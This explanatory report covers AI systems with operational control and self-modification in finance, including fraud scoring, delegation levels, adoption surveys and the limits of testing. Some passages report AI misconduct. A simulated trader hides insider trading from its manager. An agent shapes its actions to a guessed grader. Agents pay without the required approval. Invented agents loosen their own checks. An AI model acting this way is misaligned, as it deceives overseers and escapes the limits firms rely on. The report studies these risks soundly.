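# Giving AI systems operational control in financial services: unpredictable behaviour, model risk and self-modification

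## What does it mean to give an AI system operational control, or to let it change itself?

Banks, insurers, trading firms and payment companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect fraud, price loans, handle claims and trade securities. In some cases the software informs a person, who then decides. In others the firm has given it operational control, which means it can carry out an action, such as blocking a payment or sending an order to an exchange, without a person approving it first. Some systems also keep changing while in use, by adjusting their own settings or learning from new data. Firms have practical reasons for both arrangements, such as speed, but in both cases nobody can fully predict what the software will do next.

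When a customer clicks "purchase" in a web shop, the shop's payment company normally sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it (Visa, 2026). If the shop uses the payment processor Stripe, a fraud system called Radar first gives the payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 75 or above counts as high risk, and Radar blocks such payments by default. The sample record for a blocked payment has a score of 92, a message telling the seller that the charge was "too risky", and a status code meaning that the request never went to the network. The customer's bank therefore doesn't get to decide, though it might have judged the payment more accurately.

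No person reviews the refusal before it happens, and nobody could in the time. Stripe's *How we built it*, from about 2023, reports that Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a transaction in under 100 milliseconds. A seller who recognises the customer can add the card to an allow list afterwards. That protects the next payment, but Radar does not retry the one it refused.

In the same account, Stripe reported that Radar wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would block about 999 legitimate payments. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. These are round numbers and the true share could differ considerably, but a low error rate does not mean that a given block is probably correct.

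### The basic terms

Radar is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from fitting data on past payments and their outcomes, not from rules that people wrote. Anyone can read a rule such as "refuse orders above $2,000 from a card first seen today" and know what it will do. Radar's score comes from a deep neural network, a large set of numerical weights that are arranged in layers and set by a training procedure. Stripe admits that it finds the scores hard to explain to sellers.

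Bankers use the broader term "model". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies it to a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Both a regression with many coefficients and a neural network qualify. The term excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theory.

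Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The definition includes misuse because a correctly built model that predicts card fraud well can still do badly on bank transfers. How much care a model needs depends on its materiality, meaning the size of the business it affects and the purpose it serves. Validation is a critical check of whether the model performs as expected and where it fails, done by people independent enough to object. Banks generally validate a model before its first use, as part of a wider routine called model risk management.

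A model that passes validation can later become less accurate, even if nobody changes it, because of drift. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to outcomes. If customers move from laptops to phones, the inputs change. If thieves learn to imitate ordinary shopping, the inputs may look the same as before, but a purchase that looks ordinary is now more likely to be fraud. Over about the first seven years of Radar, Stripe saw fraud move from mostly stolen cards towards a mix with more card testing, in which criminals try out card numbers at high speed. A model trained only on the earlier years would have had few examples of card testing to learn from.

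An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases and payment systems. Radar returns a score for one payment, whereas an agent settling a billing complaint might read the account history, look up the merchant, write to the customer and issue a refund, choosing the order of the steps as it goes. Many agents run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, and its output is partly random. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives the example of an agent that duplicates tasks, does them in the wrong order or strays outside its assigned range. The draft also suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Board dropped that idea from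 its final text in October, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported, and warned instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

### How much a firm delegates

At the low end of delegation, the system advises. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of an insurer whose language model helps claims staff with the initial review of a customer's submission. Qualified staff check the output before anyone uses it, and nothing the model writes goes straight to a customer.

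Advice is harder to distinguish from control when it goes to other software. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* (2024) describes a service that scores each card transaction from 001 to 998 and sends the score to the customer's bank, which approves or declines the transaction. The newer version takes 125 milliseconds to produce a score, according to Mastercard's *Risk decisioning*. Visa has described a similar product that examines more than 500 risk attributes in about one millisecond and also leaves the decision to the bank. Both networks formally only advise, but a bank that wants to use the score while the customer waits at the till will usually have software act on it, perhaps with a rule that declines everything above 900. If so, no person approves the refusal, and the score and the rule together have operational control, even though the score alone would count as advice.

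At the next level up, the system proposes an action and a person approves it. The Financial Stability Board calls this "human-in-the-loop" and suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. A firm can also require an agent to get a person's approval only for transactions above a set value. The Board advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, since reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to refuse. If a reviewer approves 400 recommendations a day and has never refused one, the system effectively has operational control.

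The next category is "human-on-the-loop" systems, which act while a person may intervene. One example is a chatbot that answers routine questions and alerts an employee when a customer sounds frustrated. Radar's middle band of scores is another. By default, Radar lets a payment with a score from 65 to 74 through, and on some plans it also queues the payment for the seller to review. In Stripe's sample record, the bank has already approved a queued payment with a score of 68, so the reviewer can refund the customer but cannot prevent the payment.

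At the top of the scale, the system acts alone within limits, as Radar does when it blocks a payment. FF News' *Visa harnesses real-time deep learning to enhance transaction processing* describes another case, a Visa service for banks whose own systems have gone offline. Until the bank recovers, a model trained on past transactions approves or declines payments on its behalf. People still decide how much autonomy the system gets and set its limits, but they do not look at individual decisions. The Financial Stability Board calls this role "human-in-command". People in this role may also have a kill switch, which halts or restricts the system at once. Trading firms can use one to disable an algorithm. A gentler version gradually hands work back to people.

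As defined above, a system has operational control if it can act without prior approval, even if someone can intervene. The scale describes uses rather than products, so the same software can fall at more than one point on it. Radar, for example, acts alone on a score of 80 and under possible review on a score of 70.

### How much a system changes after deployment

Self-modification here means any change that a deployed system makes to its own parameters, rules, memory, code or goals without a person approving that change. This includes updates made by a procedure that the firm approved in advance, because the people who approved the procedure have not seen the particular updates that end up affecting customers. Some of the changes included under this definition are quite harmless.

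| Change after deployment | What becomes different | Self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Nothing | No |
| Scheduled retraining with human sign-off | The model's weights, at intervals | No |
| Automatic recalibration | A few parameters, such as a threshold | Yes |
| Continuous online learning | The weights, after each new outcome or small batch | Yes |
| Agent that rewrites its memory, instructions or rules | The text or rules that steer the agent | Yes |
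| System that alters its own code or goals | The program, or what it aims at | Yes |

A lender that approves a credit scorecard and leaves its weights unchanged for three years has a fixed model. The same application gets the same score in the third year as in the first. This makes errors easy to reproduce and investigate, but it does not protect against drift.

Teams usually respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data. They compare the new version, called the challenger, with the one in use, called the champion. The challenger replaces the champion only if it passes a test, called the update gate, and someone approves the change. If the new model then causes problems, the team restores the earlier version, which is called a rollback. Mastercard offers banks a similar process, with weekly monitoring, quarterly governance reviews and "silent testing" before a refreshed model goes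 live. In silent testing, the new model typically scores real traffic while the old one still determines how that traffic is handled.

A model that blocks payments makes its own retraining harder, because no one learns whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be legitimate. Probably partly for this reason, Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure its models' performance and collect data for later models.

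Whether retraining counts as self-modification depends on whether a person approves the change, not on how often it happens. Stripe, for example, announced "nightly model training" in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. A person has approved the change if an engineer looks at each night's model and releases it, but not if the new model goes live whenever it beats the old one on an automatic test.

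Automatic recalibration is the mildest form of self-modification, and it is already common in commercial products. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes "dynamic risk thresholds", which automatically block more payments while a seller's account is under attack and return to the default setting once the attack seems to be over. A payment that would have gone through on Monday can therefore fail on Tuesday, even with the same buyer, card and order. Stripe is also phasing out its older blocking rule, which has a cut-off at 75, in favour of settings in which the seller states a preference such as "Maximize revenue" and Stripe manages the thresholds. Regulators use the term "dynamic updating" for models that recalibrate or draw in new data while in use.

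In continuous online learning the weights themselves move with each new outcome. Suppose a simple fraud model (a logistic regression) gives a payment a probability *p* of being fraudulent, and the bank later learns the truth, *y*, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest payment. The model then corrects the weight on each input *x*:

new weight = old weight + η × (*y* − *p*) × *x*

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose the model gave a purchase from a new phone a 0.10 probability of fraud, the purchase proved fraudulent, and η is 0.01. With *x* equal to 1 for "new phone", the weight on that input rises by 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.009. One report barely changes the model, but several hundred, honest or planted, change how it treats everyone who buys from a new phone. Stripe describes its models as adaptive and says that they incorporate sellers' fraud reports, but this would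 be online learning only if the reports changed the live model directly, rather than being used in the next round of training.

The two remaining forms are easiest to see in invented cases. An agent that handles disputed charges might keep notes for its own later use. After its supervisors have approved a long run of small refunds, it might add a note that refunds under $50 need no check. The agent would then behave differently even though the weights of its underlying language model had not changed, and a team monitoring only the weights would find nothing. A trading system with permission to improve its own code might speed up its order routine by deleting the check against the firm's loss limit because that step was slow. A change of goal could be as small as replacing "profit after allowing for risk" with "profit" in the quantity the system tries to maximise.

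### How the scales combine

Giving a model operational control and letting it change itself are separate choices. The model that stands in for an offline bank could have weights that nobody has altered since validation, and it would still approve and decline payments with no one watching. Conversely, an online-learning model might rank suspicious trades for a compliance analyst, changing its ranking every hour, but have no power to act on them. The fixed model will repeat any mistake on every similar payment until somebody notices, though an investigator can reproduce the mistake afterwards. The analyst can catch the online-learning model's mistakes before they take effect, but may be relying on trust formed when the model ranked trades differently.

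For most systems, a firm can therefore set the two independently. The exception is a system that can modify itself. The agent with the note about $50 refunds at first proposed refunds for a person to approve. If its notes govern when it asks for approval, writing that line also gave it operational control over small refunds, without anyone at the firm deciding that it should have it. Whether a self-modifying system stays at the level of delegation its owner chose depends on where the limit is enforced. If the payment system rejects any refund without a supervisor's code, it will keep doing so whatever the agent writes in its notes.

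## Where do financial firms let AI decide and act today?

Financial firms give learned systems operational control mainly over small decisions that they make in very large numbers, such as whether to block a card payment or approve a credit card application. AI agents have spread quickly, but most advise staff or prepare work for a person to approve. Few firms let an agent place a trade or make a payment by itself.

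### How many firms use agents

The widest recent survey is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre surveyed 352 financial firms around the world, including 203 fintechs (technology-led newcomers) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. It found that 52% were using agentic AI, with 29% still testing agents and 23% having put them into wider use. Fintechs were more likely to be using agents than traditional institutions (57% compared with 45%), but nearly all of the difference came from pilots. The shares that had put agents into wider use were 25% and 23%.

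Even 23% is probably too high for the industry as a whole. The Centre approached firms through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and senior managers and technology leads answered voluntarily. The Centre warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to reply. The figure also includes banks regardless of how much power their agents have, whether the agents move money or only gather documents for an analyst.

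The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, asked more directly about how much power firms give AI in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. Firms could report several kinds of use, which correspond roughly to levels on the delegation scale.

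| What the agents do | Share of firms | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | Advises |
| Act, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | Proposes those actions, may take others alone |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Acts alone within limits |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% | Acts alone within wide limits |

The 2% figure, about two firms, understates how common delegation is. An agent that carries out actions within predefined rules normally needs no approval for each one, so 46% is a better estimate of the share of these firms that had given an agent some operational control. That control was usually over minor tasks, and the most common agents helped with office work and coding. DIGIT found that no more than 9% of firms were using agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes,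 or planned to in the coming year.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, gives very different numbers from the British one, but most of the apparent conflict may come from what each survey counts as autonomy. The Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. That is about 58% of all the firms. In the British survey, between 46% and 70% of firms must fall into at least one of the three categories above decision support, depending on how much the categories overlap, so the two results may be quite close.

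The 2% is also not comparable with a similar figure from 2024. In that year's British survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The regulators counted uses of any kind of AI in 2024, whereas the 2026 figure covers firms with agents.

All these answers come from the firms themselves, some of which may not know their own systems well. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

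### What the systems do in each function

The Cambridge Centre also asked firms about every kind of AI in individual functions. The middle columns below show its percentages. The last column is an estimate based on deployments that firms and regulators have described.

| Function | Fully deployed | Pilot or in development | Typical level of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 29% | 28% | Acts alone on high-risk payments |
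| Payments monitoring | 22% | 25% | Advises, or acts alone where it can block |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% | Acts alone on some consumer credit, advises on business loans |
| Anti-money-laundering and identity checks | 24% | 28% | Advises investigators |
| Trading and portfolio analysis | 8% | 24% | Older algorithms act alone, agents advise |
| Insurance claims | 7% | 18% | Advises claims staff |
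| Back-office process automation | 32% | 47% | Proposes, and a person approves |

The figure for claims is low partly because most of the firms that answered were not insurers. Seven per cent was 23 of the roughly 330 firms that responded on this point. No sector supplied more than 74 firms to the whole survey, so if all 23 were insurers, they would be at least 31% of the insurers surveyed. The figure for trading has the same weakness, since many of the firms don't trade.

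The clearest examples of AI with operational control are in fraud detection, where Stripe's system, for instance, blocks high-risk payments. Newer AI agents have less freedom, even in fraud detection. At one large bank, an agent drafts new fraud rules, but analysts approve each one before it takes effect.

The use of AI in credit decisions is more mixed. The Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations are not binding, reported in its June draft that banks remain cautious about using AI for core decisions in the front office, the part of a bank that deals with clients, because they worry about risk and about whether they could explain the results. But the draft also describes several banks whose models approve or decline applications for credit cards, car loans and higher credit limits. These models use established methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision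 trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

For business loans, banks more often use AI to prepare the decision. One medium-sized bank has an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from a company's financial documents and drafts a credit proposal in 15 minutes, a task that used to take staff more than a day. The bank put the accuracy of the extraction at over 80%, so almost one figure in five could be wrong, and the credit officer who reads the draft still has to check it carefully.

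In anti-money-laundering work, firms use models to look for unusual transactions and hidden links between accounts, and language models to draft reports for investigators. Insurers use AI in a similar way for some underwriting. One large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view of a client. Its system now drafts an assessment in about 45 seconds, while the old process took one to three days. The underwriting team then reviews the draft, so a client may wait much longer than 45 seconds for an answer.

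Trading algorithms have sent orders to exchanges for many years without a person approving each one, and the Financial Stability Board lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI. But it found little evidence that firms let generative AI, the newer kind that produces text or other content, trade fully autonomously. Firms were instead exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution.

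Later news is consistent with this. 凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times, reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. This presumably refers to choosing what to buy or sell, since large firms routinely let software time and split up orders that a trader has already chosen. Two weeks later, the Bank of England warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility as its use in trading and payments expands, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). That warning is about what could happen as use grows, so it does not imply that autonomous trading by AI agents is already common.

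### What individual firms allow

BNY, a New York bank that moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, has nearly 140 "digital employees". Each is built from several agents and has its own login and a human supervisor. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* describes one that repairs cross-border payments with faulty addresses. It uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Australia, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Another reads clients' questions about late transfers, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a manager to review. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that a third kind finds flaws in software, writes the patch and submits it to a manager for approval.

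These agents can therefore read, search and draft without approval, but a person approves the payment, the message or the patch. BNY's payment checks used to take five or six minutes and now take under 30 seconds. If that time includes the human review, the reviewer has very little time to notice a mistake.

Microsoft also reports that reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's work, which it attributes to old habits rather than errors. That may be true, but Microsoft, which supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools, gives no error rate to check this against.

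On a smaller scale, First Internet Bank of Indiana uses AI agents to check whether small-business loan applications comply with the rules. A review that took eight to ten hours now takes less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). This check is separate from deciding whether to lend, so the time saved does not show that agents approve loans.

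British banks have been preparing agents that deal with customers directly. In December 2025 the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, expected the first to reach the market "in earnest" early in 2026 (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). By October, 16% of firms in the British survey used agents for automated customer communications, and planned deployments would bring this to 34%. These agents may well send answers without approval. A wrong answer can cost a customer money, but they have much less power than an agent that can settle a complaint or move savings.

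In *The Mills Review*, the FCA also expects consumers to have their own agents acting on their behalf soon. Four large American firms have already said that outside agents cannot move customers' money. JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said so within one week in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised connections read account balances.

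One reason for the caution is that banks' fraud and identity controls were meant for human customers. Two industry leaders made this point at a conference in June, as Pape reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026). When an unfamiliar program enters the right password, a bank can't easily tell whether the customer sent the program. The firms are still open to some automation. JPMorgan is building a cash "sweep", a type of service that moves idle money between accounts, and Bank of America is working out with agent developers who should be liable when something goes wrong.

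### Why firms delegate

The need for speed makes it almost unavoidable to give AI operational control in card payments, but it is a weaker reason to do so elsewhere. BNY's agent can read an email that arrives from Hong Kong at 2 a.m. New York time and prepare a reply for a manager to approve, so the client still gets an answer the same day. Much of the gain in back-office work comes from faster preparation, which firms can get without giving up human approval.

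A more general reason is the volume of work. BNY's payments team used to make thousands of manual corrections a day, and the bank processes more than 500,000 images of cheques daily. It first tried ordinary automation, in which programmers scripted each step on each screen. The scripts kept breaking because the bank had a mixture of old and new systems, and maintaining them took so much effort that, according to a BNY manager, "the humans were effectively doing two jobs instead of one". A machine-learning system copes better with misspelt addresses and bad handwriting, because nobody could write rules for every case.

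Firms also hope to save money, but the evidence that they do is weaker. In the Cambridge Centre's survey, 40% of firms said AI had increased their profits and 43% saw no change. More than half found the value of AI hard to measure, as did 76% of large institutions. The Centre adds that many respondents probably championed AI in their firms and so had an incentive to report good results.

Case studies can also mislead because they rarely include the figures needed to judge a model, and firms have little reason to volunteer their failures. The Financial Stability Board describes a regional bank whose models flagged over 95% of small-business loans that later went bad, at least three months in advance. More than 80% of the borrowers the bank identified as at risk then avoided default. However, a model that flagged nearly every borrower would also catch 95% of the bad loans, and most of the borrowers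 it flagged would avoid default without any help. Judging the bank's models would require knowing how many healthy businesses they flagged and how similar borrowers fared without the bank's intervention.

The last reason is that criminals adapt. They now use AI to create fake identities and imitate faces in identity checks, and the Financial Stability Board warns that firms that don't adopt AI may become less able to control fraud. Unlike the other reasons, this one supports self-modification as well as operational control. A fixed model can handle millions of payments quickly and cheaply, but if thieves change their methods every week, the firm has a reason to let the model change without waiting for the next round of human approval.

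## Why can testing not fully predict what a learned system will do?

Before a firm lets a learned system block payments or approve loans, it normally tests the system on past or simulated cases. The test shows how the system handled one sample of cases under the conditions of the time. In use, the system will meet different cases and conditions, some of which its own decisions help create. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, and when they act as agents, they may have to get many steps right in a row. Testing still reduces uncertainty, and in simple cases the firm can calculate by how much.

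### Too many inputs to test

Stripe's Radar checks more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment. If each could take only two values, the number of possible payments would have at least 302 digits. A hand-written rule has as many possible inputs, but a tester can check a rule that refuses orders above $2,000 by trying a few orders on either side of the limit. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody knows in advance where its behaviour changes.

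Testers therefore have to sample. Suppose a bank runs a model on 10,000 cases, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that. But at a million decisions a day, a rate of 0.03% means 300 failures daily. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the bank would need to test about three million cases and find no failures.

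The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which financial data often are not. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied AI agents that trade cryptocurrency on their company's own platforms. Positions opened on the same day tended to do well or badly together, and treating them as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Since margins shrink with the square root of the number of cases, 10,000 cases with this degree of dependence would provide only as much information as about 1,600 independent ones. The limit in the bank's example would then rise to nearly 1,900 failures a day.

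Testers can also look for particular faults, such as a loan model that treats men and women differently, but somebody has to think of the fault first. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) partly automated the search for possible faults. They had a language model suggest factors that might sway a loan decision, then changed one factor at a time in up to 2,500 synthetic applications. Two of the seven models they tested, both from Google's Gemma family, approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal versions. Both also favoured applicants with good English. In most of the decisions that changed, the models' written reasoning did not give these factors as a reason, so a reviewer relying on that reasoning would probably have missed their influence.

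The applications were artificial, and the study does not show that any lender's system behaves this way. Its method also finds only the factors that the first model suggests.

### Conditions that change after the test

Even a large, careful test uses past data, which can mislead when market conditions change, even if the system stays the same. The trading agents in Barton and colleagues' record typically took positions five times as large as the sum they put up, borrowing the rest, however volatile the market was. Losses forced the closure of 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of market conditions and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. A test during a quiet month would therefore have understated the risk in a volatile one about sixfold.

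A change in conditions can also turn a good policy into a bad one. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested trading agents on three periods of the US stock market. Letting the agents bet on falling prices raised their returns by 9.0 percentage points in 2022, when the market fell, but lowered them by 14.4 points in 2020, because the agents placed their bets after the crash and prices then recovered. A firm that had tested its agents only on 2022 would have had good reason to let them make these bets.

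Longer tests are the obvious remedy, but many researchers have not run them. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Of the ten that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

Testing a language model over a longer period creates a different problem, because its training data may cover the years being tested. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. This recall did not improve its trades in Wang's test, but a firm can't assume that it never will. Any gain from recall would disappear in live use, because the training data can't include future price movements.

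### Decisions that change the data

Like a system that blocks payments, a lender never learns how the cases it refused would have turned out. Suppose its model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 300, mostly freelancers with irregular incomes. If 2% of the 700 default, the model looks excellent. But perhaps 280 of the 300 would also have repaid, and the lender can't tell from its records. It could approve a few of them at random to find out, at the cost of some bad loans. Otherwise it will train and test each new model on applicants that the old model selected.

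Criminals and other firms' systems also adapt to a model's decisions, so the test used to justify deploying it may have included few of the cases the model later handles.

Language models can pick up their own past decisions faster, because many systems look up similar past cases before deciding a new one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged requests against written policies with three past cases in view. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The effect was still 21.8 points when the model was warned that the records might be wrong and that the written criteria decide.

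Only four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes in this way, and the researchers altered the records by hand. Still, a system that files its own decisions as precedents could influence itself in the same way, with one wrong refusal making the next more likely. A test that starts with a clean set of records would not detect this. Barton and colleagues saw a related problem in an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had been deleted from its instructions. The agent was still citing the deleted text three weeks later.

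### Targets that only approximate the goal

Training needs a measurable target, but what a firm wants is often hard to measure. A bank may want to make loans that customers can afford, but train its model to predict missed payments in the first 12 months. A borrower who keeps up payments for a year by running up debts elsewhere then counts as a success. If the bank tests the model against the same 12-month measure, the model can pass even though the measure is a poor guide to whether customers can afford their loans.

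A check can miss an error because it measures the wrong thing, as one task in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows. *Bank-World* tested four leading models as agents on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. The task was to divide $40,000 in cash among three partners, allowing for other assets each had received, including an unpaid $275 claim that belonged to one partner, Ava. Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 left the claim out of the calculation in 15 of their 16 attempts. Their payments still added up to exactly $40,000, but Ava received $165 too much and the other two received $96.25 and $68.75 too little. A check that tested only whether the accounts balanced would have passed all 16 attempts.

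An agent can also choose its actions to satisfy the test. In an early version of another task, Gemini considered paying a customer a single credit of $204. It then split the credit in two, reasoning that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one". Either method was acceptable, so the split did no harm, but Gemini based it on a guess about the grader that would make no sense in a real bank.

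In the best-known early experiment, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues put a language model in charge of a simulated portfolio and under pressure to make money. The model received an inside tip, often traded on it despite instructions not to, and then hid the reason from its manager. The experiment showed that such behaviour was possible, but it couldn't show how common it would be in a real trading firm, because the researchers had designed the situation to encourage insider trading and the model is now long out of date.

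### Answers that vary with wording and chance

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable candidate, so in theory it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time.

A model that passes a test may respond differently when given the same input again. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, repeated financial tasks, such as answering questions about banks' annual reports, 16 times in each setting. At zero temperature, two small models produced identical text every time, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. One cause is that servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group slightly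 changes the arithmetic. A bank could therefore get a different answer to the same question depending on how many other customers were using the server.

These results call for some caution. Khatchadourian and Franco work for IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. They also counted any difference in wording as variation, even if the substance was the same. Finally, 16 identical answers out of 16 are still compatible with a variation rate of up to 17%, by the same reasoning as in the 10,000-test-case example.

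Barton and colleagues measured decisions instead of wording. They gave models each recorded market situation three times, at a temperature of 0.6, and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed what it traded, or whether it bought or sold, in 35% of situations. Two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes did not measurably affect the quality of the trades, which was no better than chance. But a firm that watched either Qwen model handle a situation once would have learned very little about what it would do in the same situation the next time.

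The way a system presents information to AI agents can affect their choices as much as chance does. The agents on Barton and colleagues' platform saw a list of the three fastest-rising assets. They chose the third-placed asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but not on the list. If an engineer lengthened the list to five, the agents would probably buy different assets, even though the model and its instructions had not changed.

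Some models are less sensitive to wording than others. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) measures how much of the variation in loan decisions comes from the applicant, the wording of the lender's instructions and chance. For two Gemma models, most of the explainable variation came from the applicant, as a lender would hope. Yet Arcuschin and colleagues found that the tone of the application swayed models of the same family, so stability under one kind of rewording does not guarantee stability under another.

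### Errors that build up over many steps

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each of 100 independent steps will complete all of them only about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to about 90%. To complete 99% of such tasks without error, the agent would need to be right 99.99% of the time at each step. An agent can therefore score 99% on a test of single steps and still fail most of the long tasks it is used for.

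Real steps are seldom independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, and some tasks are harder than others. *Bank-World* shows how much this can change the result. Rupawalla had each model attempt each task eight times, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 55% of its attempts at the 25 single-assignment tasks. If every attempt had had the same 55% chance, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than 1% of tasks. It did so on eight of the 25, and on five others it never succeeded. A firm that could identify those eight tasks might reasonably give the agent more freedom on them.

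Grok 4.7 was much less predictable. In the other 25 tasks, which involved conversations with a simulated bank employee, it succeeded at least once on 22 but did not succeed in all eight trials on any. A single trial would have been misleading for many of these tasks. This fits the argument in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that better ability does not automatically bring reliability, and that testers should measure the two separately.

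Many of the failures came after the agent had done the difficult part. In the single-assignment tasks, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to carry out all the required actions in 173 of them. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) similarly reports that finding the right files and delivering the work correctly limited agents more than mathematics did. On the harder spreadsheet tasks in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), the best agent got the final figures right only 59% of the time. The stronger agents' errors usually came from a misreading or a lack of professional judgement.

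In the most worrying failures in *Bank-World*, agents acted without the required approval. Rupawalla checked nine tasks in which agents needed approval for a specific payment or similar action. Agents went ahead in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those they had no approval for the exact amount. Grok was inconsistent, but it never went ahead without this approval.

The failure rates describe these 50 tasks and may be higher or lower elsewhere, including in a real bank. The simulated banks let these payments through, whereas a real payment system could reject any payment without a matching approval. Rupawalla also used AI, including some of the models he was testing, to help write the tasks, play the employee and grade the work.

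### Tests of agents that trade or manage cash

Wang's trading test is among the most careful so far, partly because it releases each headline only after its actual minute of publication. Many earlier tests matched headlines to prices by date, which let an agent trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news from that evening. Wang found that this fault could make a losing strategy look profitable. A simple rule of buying on good headlines and betting against bad ones gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it had to wait for publication and trade at the next morning's price.

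Such faults may be common. None of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed fully documented the timing of its information, whether the model might have memorised the period, or its trading costs. Without that documentation, a firm has little reason to trust a result, even though the result may be right.

In Wang's own test, six models traded 56 large US stocks once a week across 91 runs. No run showed a statistically significant gain beyond what its exposure to the market and to common types of stock would explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. In the crash of 2020, the agents cut their stock holdings from 69% of their money at the market's peak to 14% at its low, and had raised them to only 42% by the end of June, so they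 missed much of the recovery.

The test can't rule out skill, because a single year's run would reveal only a very large advantage, of roughly 14% a year. The agents also lacked special data, tools or long-term memory, all of which a trading firm might supply.

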